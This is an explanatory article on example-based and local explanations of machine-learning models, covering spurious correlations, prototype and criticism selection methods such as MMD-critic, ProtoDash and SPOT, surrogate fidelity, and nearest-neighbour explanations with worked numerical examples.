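# Explanation by example and local explanation of machine-learning decisions

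## Two ways to explain a trained model's decisions

Explanation by example and local explanation are two ways to explain the decisions of a machine-learning model, a program that derives its rules from data instead of receiving them from a programmer. An explanation by example consists of cases, so someone who wants to know why a model turned down a loan applicant might see other applicants the model treated the same way, or the past applications that shaped the model. A local explanation describes how the model behaves over a limited range of inputs, often one input and slight variations on it. Both belong to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), a field that developed because many of the most accurate models are black boxes, which means that anyone can observe their outputs but the computation is too complex for a person to read.

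### A small classifier and what it learns

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. This is the running example in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of how models come to rely on the wrong cues. Suppose the classifier receives only two features, or measurable properties, of each photograph: the shape of the bird's bill, and whether the background is water or land. It is trained on 100 photographs of waterbirds and 100 of landbirds, each with a label, the right answer as recorded by a person. Waterbirds spend a lot of time on water, so 95 of them have water behind them, and 95 of the landbirds have land. Bills are harder to make out, and judging by the bill alone gives the right answer nine times in ten.

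Training is a search for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on these examples. The background alone gives the right class for 190 photographs, and the bill alone for 180. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two features point to different classes on 28 photographs, and the background is right on 19 of those. A rule that minimises errors therefore uses only the background. The classifier has learned a correlation, a regularity linking a feature to the label, without learning why it holds. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of some 400 works, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) write more generally that a machine-learning model "only discovers correlations among the data it learns from".

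The correlation is real, but at a zoo where every enclosure has a pond, the classifier would label every bird "waterbird". If half the birds there are landbirds, its accuracy falls from 95 percent to 50. A spurious correlation, in this sense, is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not where people use the model. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines the idea formally by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none. The background at the zoo carries no information about the label because it never varies.

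Spurious correlation has other definitions. Statisticians usually mean a correlation that is not causal, but *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) shows that such a correlation can still be useful. The phase of the tide correlates with the brightness of the night because the moon drives both. Shifting the tide would not change the light, but the relationship is stable, so a forecaster could use it. The bird survey instead defines spuriousness by the task. If the aim were to sort photographs by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bill would be a distraction. For someone about to deploy a model, the definition based on use seems the most practical, because it depends on whether a pattern will still hold at the zoo.

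Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2 percent of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2 percent did. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it (0.5 is chance). Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana.

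Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in disease rates was responsible by building training sets that differed in little else. When both hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on data from the hospitals it was trained on. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, it scored higher on data from those two hospitals but not in Indiana. The researchers caution that other hospital-specific factors may also have contributed.

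Training data alone doesn't reliably show which patterns a model relies on. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. In the training data, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word *never* appears. Ravuru and Srivastava took ten such surface patterns, rewrote sentences to remove each pattern without changing the relation between the sentences, and measured how the model's output changed. Patterns that occur together were removed together, so the measured effects are upper limits for each. The language model BERT relied on nine of the patterns, and the closely related RoBERTa relied on six. Neither relied on a pattern with an odds ratio of 10.01, which an explanation based only on the data could have ranked first.

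### Examples and subspaces

A post-hoc explanation is made after a model has been trained and doesn't change the model. The alternative is to use a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues sort post-hoc explanations into six groups. Four are text, visualisation, simplification of the whole model, and relevance scores for each feature. The other two are explanations by example and local explanations.

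Explanations by example, in their wording, extract "representative examples that grasp the inner relationships and correlations found by the model". This is a demanding standard, because the examples must show what the model itself found. For the bird classifier, a good set of examples would show the link between water and the output "waterbird". Photographs showing the differences between bills would teach more about birds but would not show what the classifier does.

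Local explanations, according to the same survey, divide up the solution space and explain "less complex solution subspaces that are relevant for the whole model". The survey does not define "solution space", but the most workable reading is that a subspace is a region of the input space defined by conditions such as "age under 30". A credit model may weigh dozens of factors overall and still follow a very simple rule in one region, such as refusing every applicant under 30 who has no income. Relevance to the whole model is harder to ensure, because a description can be correct about a region that contains hardly any applicants.

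The six groups overlap, partly because they mix the form of an explanation with its scope. An explanation is local if it concerns one input or the inputs near it, and global if it concerns the model as a whole. An explanation by example can be either. A prototype, for instance, is a real case chosen because it is typical. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) point out in *Alike Parts* that a prototype can link a single prediction to similar training cases, and that a few prototypes together can approximate the model's decision boundaries everywhere.

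### What a representative case represents

A "representative" case may represent the dataset, a class, or the model's behaviour. A medium-sized bird in the middle of the frame, in daylight, is typical of the 200 photographs but tells a viewer little about either class. A mallard on a lake is typical of waterbirds. A sparrow in front of a pond is typical of neither the dataset nor a class, but it could be the most useful case for understanding this classifier's behaviour, because the classifier labels it "waterbird".

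Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, observe that most methods select prototypes without using the model. These prototypes summarise the data, so they would stay the same if the classifier were replaced with a different one trained on the same photographs. They provide information about the model only when someone runs the model on them and looks for errors, or when the selection uses the model's outputs or its internal representation of the inputs. "Typical of a class" can also refer to either the class a person recorded or the class the model predicted, and these differ for the sparrow at the pond. Karolczak and Stefanowski attach the predicted class to each prototype.

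In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) tested methods that retrieve the training case most relevant to a given input, and showed that a method can succeed by one standard and fail by another. In one test, they replaced the trained model with a randomly initialised one. If a method ranks the training cases in nearly the same order for both models, its explanations do not depend on what the trained model has learned. In another test, they measured how often the retrieved case belongs to the class the model predicted, with a score of 1 if it always does.

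Euclidean distance between raw inputs, such as pixel values, necessarily fails the randomisation test because it doesn't use the model. It still scored 0.615 on the class test, so a viewer would often have found its choices sensible. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example shaped the model's output, passed the randomisation test but scored only 0.372 on the class test. Hanawa and colleagues count that low score against influence functions as a way of showing similar cases. This is reasonable, since most people will find an explanation like "this is a cat because that was a dog" broken. The estimates may still be correct, because a training example can affect an output without resembling the input or sharing its class.

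### Three questions about an output

Someone who sees the output "waterbird" for the sparrow may want to know what in the photograph led the current model to that output. Local explanations address that question, and here the answer is the pond. Similar cases address it less directly. Poché and colleagues say that similar cases can give a user confidence in a prediction or help explain a misclassification, but the user has to work out what makes the cases similar.

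They may instead want to know what in the training data produced the output. Influence methods address this by estimating how the output would differ if the model had been trained on other data. These estimates are judged against the leave-one-out effect, which is the actual change in the output after retraining the model without one training example. For the sparrow, the source is the many training photos of waterbirds on water.

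Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that methods for scoring input features and methods for scoring training examples use much the same mathematics and differ mainly in what they score. But the answers to the two questions are not interchangeable. The training photograph most similar to the sparrow at the pond might be another sparrow at another pond, labelled "landbird". That photograph is evidence against the rule the classifier learned, and adding more like it would have weakened the rule. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, describe example-based methods in general as aiming at causal links between training data and model behaviour. That description suits influence methods well, but a method that only retrieves a similar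 example can't be expected to find such links.

The person may instead want to know how the model behaves in general, and then explaining a single decision isn't enough. Global methods explain this with a simple imitation of the model over all inputs, prototypes selected with the help of the model's outputs, or a collection of local explanations broad enough to cover the different things the model does. Poché and colleagues note that influence can also be global, when the aim is to find the training examples that matter most to the model overall.

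### Surrogates and fidelity

A surrogate is a simple model that someone fits to imitate the outputs of a black-box model. A global surrogate has to imitate it on all inputs, a local surrogate only near a chosen one; LIME, a widely used method of local explanation, fits the local kind. Fidelity is how closely the outputs match. For a classifier $f$, a surrogate $g$ and a set $S$ of inputs, a natural measure is the share of inputs on which the two agree:

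$$\text{fidelity}(g, S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \mathbf{1}[g(x) = f(x)]$$

This formula doesn't use the right answers, so a surrogate with perfect fidelity reproduces the model's mistakes, as it should. Prototypes can also act as a surrogate if each input takes the class of its nearest prototype, and Karolczak and Stefanowski evaluate their prototypes by fidelity.

Fidelity depends heavily on the choice of $S$. Suppose an inspector sees only the bird classifier's outputs and fits a surrogate that classifies birds by their bills. The surrogate agrees with the classifier on 172 of the 200 training photographs, a fidelity of 86 percent, although the classifier ignores bills entirely. They agree because each mostly matches the labels. On 100 birds at the zoo, half of each kind, the classifier outputs "waterbird" every time and the surrogate about 50 times, so fidelity drops to 50 percent.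 The surrogate would classify about 90 of these birds correctly and the classifier about 50, so an inspector who looked only at the training photographs would think the classifier much better than it is. Perturbations, altered copies of an input made to see how the output changes, would expose the error quickly, because replacing the water with grass changes the classifier's output but not the surrogate's.

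### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Another advantage of the bill-shape surrogate is that any birdwatcher would find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on models that process language, distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. The paper's example is a text generator that learns from explanations people have written. Its explanations tend to be convincing because it learned to write like those people, but nothing in that training ties them to the model whose decision they are meant to explain. The paper also imagines a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. An explanation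 that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind to give this judge.

The gap arises because people judge plausibility by what they know of the task, and a model can reach the same answers in a different way. Explanations that show real cases can still mislead. Poché and colleagues give the example of a method that presents photographs of two red, round objects as similar. A viewer may conclude that the model relied on colour when it actually relied on shape.

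Definitions of explainability don't always guard against this. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define it as giving details or reasons that make a model's functioning clear or easy to understand for a given audience. Their survey also cites an account on which an explanation must be an accurate proxy for the decision maker, but their final definition omits this requirement. Without it, a misleading explanation that everyone finds clear might qualify.

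Faithfulness is also much harder to measure, because nobody has a readable account of the model's reasoning to compare an explanation with. Hanawa and colleagues noted in 2020 that no standard test existed, and they settled for minimal requirements, which can rule out a method but not show that it is faithful. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) adds a third quality to assess separately from plausibility and faithfulness. This is utility, or whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals. Sun still counts reliable evaluation among the field's difficulties, and part of the thesis tests existing measures of faithfulness for the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before they answer.

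## Choosing prototypes and criticisms

Most datasets contain far more cases than anyone can look at, so explaining by example begins with choosing which cases to show. K-medoids clustering, a long-established method, looks for the k cases that minimise the total distance from every case in the dataset to its nearest chosen case, and uses them as prototypes. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that prototypes alone rarely convey a complex dataset. Because people tend to over-generalise from typical cases, the paper's method, MMD-critic, also selects criticisms, which are real cases that the prototypes represent badly.

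### A score for a set of prototypes

MMD-critic takes a dataset, a similarity kernel, and the number of prototypes and criticisms to return. A similarity kernel is a function $k(x, y)$ that scores how alike two cases are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y)=\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2)$, which equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The constant $\gamma$ controls how quickly it falls.

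With a kernel, one can also compare whole collections of cases. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two collections are, using only average similarities. For a dataset of $n$ cases and a set $S$ of $m$ prototypes drawn from it, the squared discrepancy is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)$$

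If the prototypes have exactly the same make-up as the dataset, the three averages are equal and the discrepancy is zero. The first term doesn't depend on the prototypes, so minimising the discrepancy amounts to maximising

$$J(S)=\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)$$

Jitkrittum (2017), in slides with the same title as the paper, calls the two terms relevancy and redundancy. Prototypes score well if they resemble much of the data but not each other.

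Suppose there are five cases, four of which (A, B, C and D) form a cluster with a similarity of 0.8 to each other. The fifth, E, is an outlier with a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. Every case has a similarity of 1 to itself. A cluster case's similarities to all five cases add up to 3.5, and the outlier's add up to 1.4. If A is the only prototype, its relevance is 2/5 × 3.5 = 1.40 and its redundancy is 1, so the score is 1.40 − 1 = 0.40.

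| Prototypes | Relevance | Redundancy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.56 | 1.00 | −0.44 |
| A, B | 1.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| A, E | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| A, B, C | 1.40 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| A, B, E | 1.12 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

A large dataset has too many possible sets to score them all, so MMD-critic uses greedy search, adding at each step the case that raises the score most. It starts with a cluster case, say A, and then adds B, which gives a score of 0.50, compared with 0.43 for adding the outlier, E. Adding E would make the pair less redundant, but E resembles so little of the data that the pair would lose more in relevance. For the third prototype, the search chooses E, because adding it gives 0.56, compared with 0.53 for C. Whether an unusual case counts as a prototype therefore depends on how many prototypes the user asks for. In their slides, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo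 list a rule for choosing that number as future work.

### The guarantee for greedy search

Greedy search never reverses an early choice, so it can miss the best set. However, a theorem from 1978 guarantees that the greedy score is at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the best possible score if three conditions hold: the empty set scores zero, adding a case never lowers the score, and a case never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it. The third condition, diminishing returns, is called submodularity. Methods that pick a few local explanations to represent a whole model use the same kind of search.

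Kim, Khanna and Koyejo prove these properties only for certain kernels. As Jitkrittum sets the conditions out, no similarity may be negative, every case must have the same similarity $k^*$ to itself, and this must exceed the sum of its similarities to all other cases. In addition, no two different cases may have a similarity above

$$\frac{k^*}{n^3+2n^2-2n-3}$$

For five cases and $k^*=1$, the limit is 1/162, or about 0.006. For a thousand cases, it is about one in a billion. The similarities of 0.8 in the example are far above the limit, so returns can increase instead of diminishing. In the table, adding E to A raises the score by 0.03, but adding E to A and B raises it by 0.06. Greedy search still finds the best set of every size in this example, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

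A Gaussian kernel can always meet the conditions if $\gamma$ is large enough. But then the similarity between any two different cases is close to zero, so the kernel gives hardly any information about which cases are typical. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes the objective as approximately submodular, which seems to describe ordinary use better than the theorem does.

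### Criticisms

After choosing the prototypes, MMD-critic looks for places where they and the data differ most. It uses the witness function, which is a case's average similarity to the whole dataset minus its average similarity to the prototypes:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k(x,x_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\in S}k(x,x_j)$$

With A and B as prototypes, the value at the outlier, E, is 0.28 − 0.10 = 0.18. At C, another case in the cluster, it is 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10. The value is positive where the prototypes under-represent the data and negative where they over-represent it. Here they over-represent the cluster, which makes up 80 percent of the dataset but 100 percent of the prototypes. MMD-critic ranks cases by absolute value, so E becomes the criticism. In principle, a criticism could also be an ordinary case from an over-represented region.

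If the user asks for several criticisms, a second term penalises near-copies. The method maximises the sum of $|f(x)|$ over the criticisms plus $\log\det K_C$, where $K_C$ is the matrix of similarities among them. The determinant shrinks towards zero as the cases become more alike. The total is 0.20 + ln 0.36 = −0.82 for C and D, and 0.28 + ln 0.99 = 0.27 for E and C.

In a set of photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included dogs in motion, dogs in costumes and a black-and-white picture. A reviewer for NIPS 2016, which published the paper, objected that choosing criticisms looks like outlier detection and that the paper doesn't compare the method with any existing outlier detector. The objection is reasonable because isolated cases will often have large witness values, but criticisms also depend on which cases are already prototypes. If E were already a prototype, the next criticism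 would be a case from a cluster.

### The pilot study

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo tested the method on four people. Each question showed six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and asked which group a new photograph belonged to. Each participant answered 21 questions, including three for practice, and saw the groups presented in four different ways.

| Shown for each group | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Minutes per question |
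|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 20% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 41% | 1.04 |
| Randomly chosen images | 55% | 38% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 33% | 1.86 |

The researchers call this a preliminary study, and their slides list only three participants. With so few people and such large spreads, the 12.5-point advantage of adding criticisms could easily be chance. Criticisms also made people about a third slower than prototypes alone. Another reviewer pointed out that randomly chosen criticisms might have helped just as much, and the study did not test this. Participants had to understand groups of photographs rather than a classifier's decisions, so even a much larger study of this kind would mainly show whether the examples help people understand data.

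### Learning prototypes together with their important features

A prototype is a whole case, and a viewer may not know which of its features make it typical. The Bayesian Case Model addresses this by jointly learning clusters, a prototype for each cluster, and the features that matter in that cluster. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) calls each of these sets of features a "subspace", which here does not mean a region of the input space.

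The model describes how the data could have been generated. Each cluster has one real case as its prototype and marks every feature as important or unimportant. Cases in the cluster mostly share the prototype's values for the important features. For an unimportant feature, every value is equally likely before the model is fitted to the data. In a demonstration with drawings of faces, Kim, Rudin and Shah gave the prototype's value a weight of 51 for each important feature and every other value a weight of 1. If colour is important in a cluster with a green prototype, and there are three possible colours, the expected share of green is 51/53, or 96 percent, compared with a third if colour is unimportant. A single case can also draw its features from several clusters, so a film viewer's profile might combine the horror films of one prototype with the action films of another.

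Gibbs sampling fits the model to the data by repeatedly redrawing the cluster of each feature value, the switches and the prototypes, each given the current values of the rest. A poor prototype can therefore be replaced once the clusters around it change, which greedy search does not allow. On a set of recipes, the model found a chili cluster with "Generic Chili Recipe" as its prototype and beer, chili powder and tomato as its important features.

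Kim, Rudin and Shah tested the results on 24 people, who each assigned 16 recipes to clusters after seeing only the ingredients. Half the questions showed each cluster as the ingredients of its prototype, and the other half showed it as an equally long list of top ingredients from latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard method for finding topics in documents. Across all 384 answers, people were right 85.9 percent of the time with prototypes and 71.3 percent with the lists, a statistically significant difference. They took about 32 seconds per question either way and reported no preference.

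This is much better evidence than the pilot study of MMD-critic. However, the experimenters showed the prototypes without marking their important features, so they did not test the value of the "subspaces". The result only supports showing a real recipe instead of a list of characteristic ingredients. The Bayesian Case Model also isn't a post-hoc explanation of a separate black-box model, because the clusters that people learned about were its own.

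### Weighted prototypes

MMD-critic counts every prototype equally, which is why the cluster needed two of them before the outlier was worth adding. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, give each prototype a non-negative weight. Their method maximises

$$\mathbf{w}^\top\boldsymbol{\mu}-\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{w}^\top K\mathbf{w}$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ holds each candidate's average similarity to the data and $K$ holds the similarities between candidates. At each step, ProtoDash adds the candidate with the steepest gradient, meaning the one for which a small weight would raise the score fastest, and then recalculates all the weights.

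On the five cases, ProtoDash first picks A, with a weight of 0.70. The gradient is then 0.14 for another cluster case and 0.21 for the outlier, E, so ProtoDash picks E next. The weights become 0.68 for A and 0.21 for E, which roughly reflects how common each kind of case is. A slower version, ProtoGreedy, calculates the full score for every candidate and would narrowly choose a second cluster case, which scores 0.272 against 0.267 for E. Gurumoorthy and his co-authors found the two versions practically indistinguishable in their experiments, but with very few prototypes, ProtoDash's shortcut can change what a viewer sees.

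ProtoDash works with any symmetric positive definite kernel, so it avoids the strict conditions of MMD-critic, but its guarantee is weaker. The slow version guarantees $1-e^{-\gamma_s}$, where $\gamma_s$ measures how close the score comes to diminishing returns, and the fast version guarantees less. Criticisms need no separate calculation, because the examples with the lowest weights can serve as criticisms. In the example that would be E, which is now both a prototype and a criticism.

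A third approach comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Gurumoorthy, Jawanpuria and Mishra, in *SPOT*, show that with equally weighted data the problem reduces to a simple score:

$$f(P)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i\in P}\,k(x_i,x_j)$$

SPOT counts only each case's similarity to its closest prototype. This score has diminishing returns for any kernel, so the 63 percent guarantee always applies. When the prototypes come from the dataset they represent, the score is the same as in k-medoids. On the five cases, A and B together score 0.74, while A and E score 0.88. Once A covers the cluster, adding B improves only B's own similarity. SPOT therefore picks the outlier, E, second and gives A a weight of 0.8 and E a weight of 0.2, the exact shares of the data they represent.

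The same similarities yield different prototypes depending on the method. Researchers usually compare the methods by giving each test case the label of its nearest prototype and counting how often that label is right. By this measure, SPOT's greedy version did better than MMD-critic and ProtoDash on two sets of handwritten digits and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On ImageNet it took 55 seconds, against 711 for MMD-critic and 911 for ProtoDash. Because the measure uses the recorded labels, a high score means that the prototypes summarise the data well, but it doesn't show whether a particular black-box model would label the test cases the same way.

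### Making the selection depend on the model

All these methods take the similarities as given. If the kernel compares raw inputs, such as pixels or table columns, the methods describe only the data, and the result would be the same for any model. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018), three of whose four authors had created MMD-critic, states that the method "has not been extended for explaining a model".

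The obvious remedy is to have the kernel compare the model's internal representations of the inputs instead of the inputs themselves. A neural network turns each input into a series of these representations, which are lists of numbers. They have to come from the network that needs explaining. The dog photographs in the MMD-critic paper went through an existing image network, which probably gave more sensible similarities than pixels would, but the selection then reflected how that network represents the photographs.

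Switching from a kernel on the raw features to one from the model would greatly change the selection for the bird classifier, which uses only the background. With a kernel on both raw features, a sparrow at a pond is a good candidate for a criticism because its combination of features is unusual. In the classifier's representation, it is identical to a mallard on a lake, so either could be the prototype for the output "waterbird". But nearly all the training photographs with water show waterbirds, so the prototype would most likely show a waterbird too, and the viewer would have no reason to suspect the background. A kernel from the model makes the selection depend on the model, but it does not ensure that a person can tell what the model relies on.

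Khanna and colleagues propose a different kernel, the Fisher kernel, for models whose gradients are available. It treats two cases as similar if a slight change in the model's parameters would affect the model's fit to both in the same way. In a small demonstration, they fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to 1,200 points with two labels and looked for the 40 points most similar to a chosen one. A Gaussian kernel returned the nearest points, whereas the Fisher kernel took account of their labels and the fitted decision boundary. Their method uses the Fisher kernel to select training examples that together resemble a set of test cases. Influence functions are a special case of this method.

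### Prototypes from tree ensembles

Tree ensembles provide their own measure of similarity between cases. A decision tree sorts each case through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf, which holds the tree's prediction. A random forest averages the predictions of many such trees. The proximity of two cases is the share of trees in which they reach the same leaf. Two loan applicants who share a leaf in 80 of 100 trees have a proximity of 0.8, even if they differ greatly in features that the trees hardly use.

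Tan, Soloviev and colleagues (2020), in *Tree Space Prototypes*, extended this to gradient boosted trees, where each tree corrects the ones before it and some matter far more than others. They weight each tree by the size of its contribution to the predictions. They choose prototypes with a form of k-medoids that compares each case only with prototypes of its own class. At each step, they add the prototype that brings the largest improvement in any class, so a class with varied members can receive more prototypes than a uniform one.

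On handwritten fours and nines, the prototypes chosen using the forest's distance included a hooked nine and a closed four, which were missing from those chosen using Euclidean distance. The team also asked people to predict a tree ensemble's output on car fuel-efficiency data. Participants did better with prototypes than with Shapley values, a popular way of scoring each feature's contribution (p ≈ 0.035). Unlike the dog and recipe experiments, this one tested whether examples help people predict a model's output. The evidence is modest because it comes from one dataset and the p-value is not far below the usual threshold of 0.05.

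### Kernel choice and wrong labels

An earlier version of the work, by Tan, Hooker and Wells (2016), shows how much can depend on the similarity measure alone. They used a method that draws a ball around each candidate and looks for balls that cover many cases of one class and few of the others. On a classic dataset of iris flowers, Euclidean distance led to 8 prototypes and an accuracy of 0.83, while the forest's distance led to 26 prototypes and an accuracy of 0.97. The test set had only 30 flowers, so the gap in accuracy is only four flowers, but the number of prototypes differed greatly. Eight prototypes make a short summary, while 26 are more than a quarter of the 90 training flowers.

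Kim, Khanna and Koyejo also tried a "local" kernel, which sets the similarity between cases with different labels to zero. Suppose all five cases in the example should have the same label, but someone has mislabelled D. Its similarity to every other case drops to zero. The first prototype is still A, but the second is now E, which scores 0.25 to B's 0.18. With A and E as prototypes, the witness value is 0.20 at D and 0.09 at B, so D becomes the criticism.

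That could be useful to someone cleaning the data, and Khanna and colleagues list fixing mislabelled examples as one use of their method. It distracts someone trying to understand the model, because one wrong label has changed both a prototype and the criticism. If the kernel ignored labels, the error would not affect the selection, but D could then become a prototype and appear with its wrong label. Showing the model's predicted class next to each prototype avoids presenting a recording error as the model's decision.

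### Recent evaluations

Researchers still have no settled way to compare prototype methods. In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) found that Quantus, a software library with 37 measures for evaluating explanations, offers only three for prototypes, with a focus on images. Their own benchmark, ProtoScore, scores prototypes from 0 to 1 on several properties, such as fidelity and consistency between runs, and averages the results. It covers only models with an internal representation, mainly networks that classify by comparing inputs with prototypes learned during training. It also excludes methods that place prototypes near the decision boundary, on the grounds that these don't represent the dataset. This is reasonable for a benchmark of summaries, but cases near the boundary can be among the most useful for understanding a classifier.

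Karolczak and Stefanowski evaluated three ways of choosing prototypes for random forests on six tabular datasets. They measured the fidelity of the nearest-prototype surrogate on held-out cases. A version of k-medoids that picks the same number of prototypes in each class generally did best, with fidelity ranging from 0.80 on wine quality to 1.00 on breast cancer. A decision tree trained to imitate the forest reached 0.71 and 0.92 on the same two datasets.

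They also tried adding a term to the objective that makes the prototypes differ in which features matter to the forest. With one way of scoring features, this raised fidelity on wine quality from 0.80 to 0.87. On a dataset of apples, it lowered the fidelity of another selection method from 0.79 to 0.61. Across all comparisons, the trend towards higher fidelity was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.068). The figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because they come from the settings that gave the highest fidelity on the test data.

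High fidelity here also requires the forest's own distance, which is based on how many leaves two cases share. A person comparing two rows of a table cannot count shared leaves, so they may pick a different prototype and predict a different output. Karolczak and Stefanowski have not yet tested with users whether highlighting the features that matter for both a case and its prototype brings people's choices in line with the forest's.

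## Showing the cases a model treats as similar

Prototypes summarise a whole dataset, but someone asking about one decision usually needs cases close to that input. The usual method returns the training cases whose representations at one of the network's hidden layers (the stages between input and output) are closest to the input's representation at that layer. Poché and colleagues trace a common version to Rich Caruana and co-workers, who suggested measuring distance at the last hidden layer.

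### How the nearest case changes between layers

Suppose a version of the bird classifier receives three numbers between 0 and 1 for each photograph: the brightness, the share of water in the background, and how much the bill looks like a waterbird's. The first hidden layer keeps only the water and bill values, and the second keeps only the water value. The output is "waterbird" if that value is above 0.5. The input is a photograph of a sparrow at a pond, with the values (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), to be compared with three training photographs.

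| Training photograph | Values | Distance in raw inputs | Distance in first layer | Distance in second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow in a field | (0.9, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sparrow by a stream at dusk | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mallard on a lake | (0.5, 0.8, 0.9) | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

The nearest case is different each time. In the raw inputs it is the sparrow in the field, which the classifier labels correctly. In the second layer it is the mallard, which is the farthest of the three in the raw inputs. Only the second layer reflects the rule that produced the output, and a viewer who saw only the sparrow in the field would learn nothing about that rule.

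In the class test by Hanawa and colleagues, distance at the last hidden layer scored 88 percent, well above distance between raw inputs. The high score is partly automatic, because the output is a simple function of that layer, so cases that are close there tend to get the same output. In a harder test, they merged the original classes at random into two large ones and checked whether, for example, the case retrieved for a cat was still a cat. Here the last hidden layer did no better than raw inputs (63.1 against 64.4 percent). Comparing the directions in which two cases would push the model's parameters during training scored highest on both tests, at 99.6 and 75.3 percent.

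Retrieval shows which cases lie close together in the representation, but it doesn't identify the feature that put them there. The sparrow and the mallard coincide because of the water, but real photographs of the two might also share reeds, reflections and a grey sky. Someone would have to alter these one at a time to find out which mattered. Closeness also doesn't mean that the mallard caused the output, since the classifier would probably have learned the same rule from the other waterbirds on water.

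### Comparing neighbours at every layer

A single layer gives only one view of how a network processes an input. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) retrieve the k training cases closest to the input at every layer. For each possible label, they count the neighbours with a different label. A high count means that the training data gives that label little support.

To judge whether many of an input's neighbours have labels that differ from a proposed label, the method compares their number with the counts for a calibration set of labelled cases that the network did not train on. The credibility of the proposed label is the share of calibration cases that had at least as many neighbours whose labels differed from the case's correct label. Suppose a network has four layers and k is 75, so that each input has 300 neighbours. If 120 of them have a label other than "7",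 and 30 of 750 calibration cases had at least 120 neighbours with a label other than the correct one, the credibility of "7" is 4 percent. The method outputs the label with the highest credibility, so it replaces the network's usual last step as well as explaining the output. Accuracy hardly changed on three image datasets (99.1 instead of 99.2 percent on handwritten digits).

Credibility was most useful for inputs unlike the training data. When Papernot and McDaniel gave the digit classifier pictures of letters, the network's probability for its chosen digit averaged 33 percent, while credibility averaged 6 percent. The method was less dependable for digits with small alterations designed to cause errors. One such attack cut the plain network's accuracy to 0.7 percent, and using the neighbours raised it to 94.4 percent. Against another attack, using the neighbours raised accuracy to only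 16.8 percent.

Papernot and McDaniel tested the explanations on a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football. An image network had classified the photograph as "basketball". At the last hidden layer, the ten closest training images from that class showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air. Earlier work had connected the error with skin colour, but these neighbours suggested that the ball might also matter. When they cropped out the ball, the output changed to "racket", and the new neighbours showed white tennis players, mostly on grass.

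The cropping is better evidence than the neighbours, because the search covered only the predicted class and would have returned basketball players whatever the reason for the error. The neighbours were still useful because they gave the researchers something specific to test.

### Rebuilding an input from known cases

A list of neighbours doesn't indicate how much of the input's representation they account for. SimplEx, from Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, addresses this by writing the representation as a weighted mixture. The user supplies a corpus, a set of reference cases that need not come from the training data. A doctor could use patients they have treated. If $h$ is the input's hidden representation and $h_c$ is that of corpus case $c$, SimplEx looks for the mixture closest to $h$:

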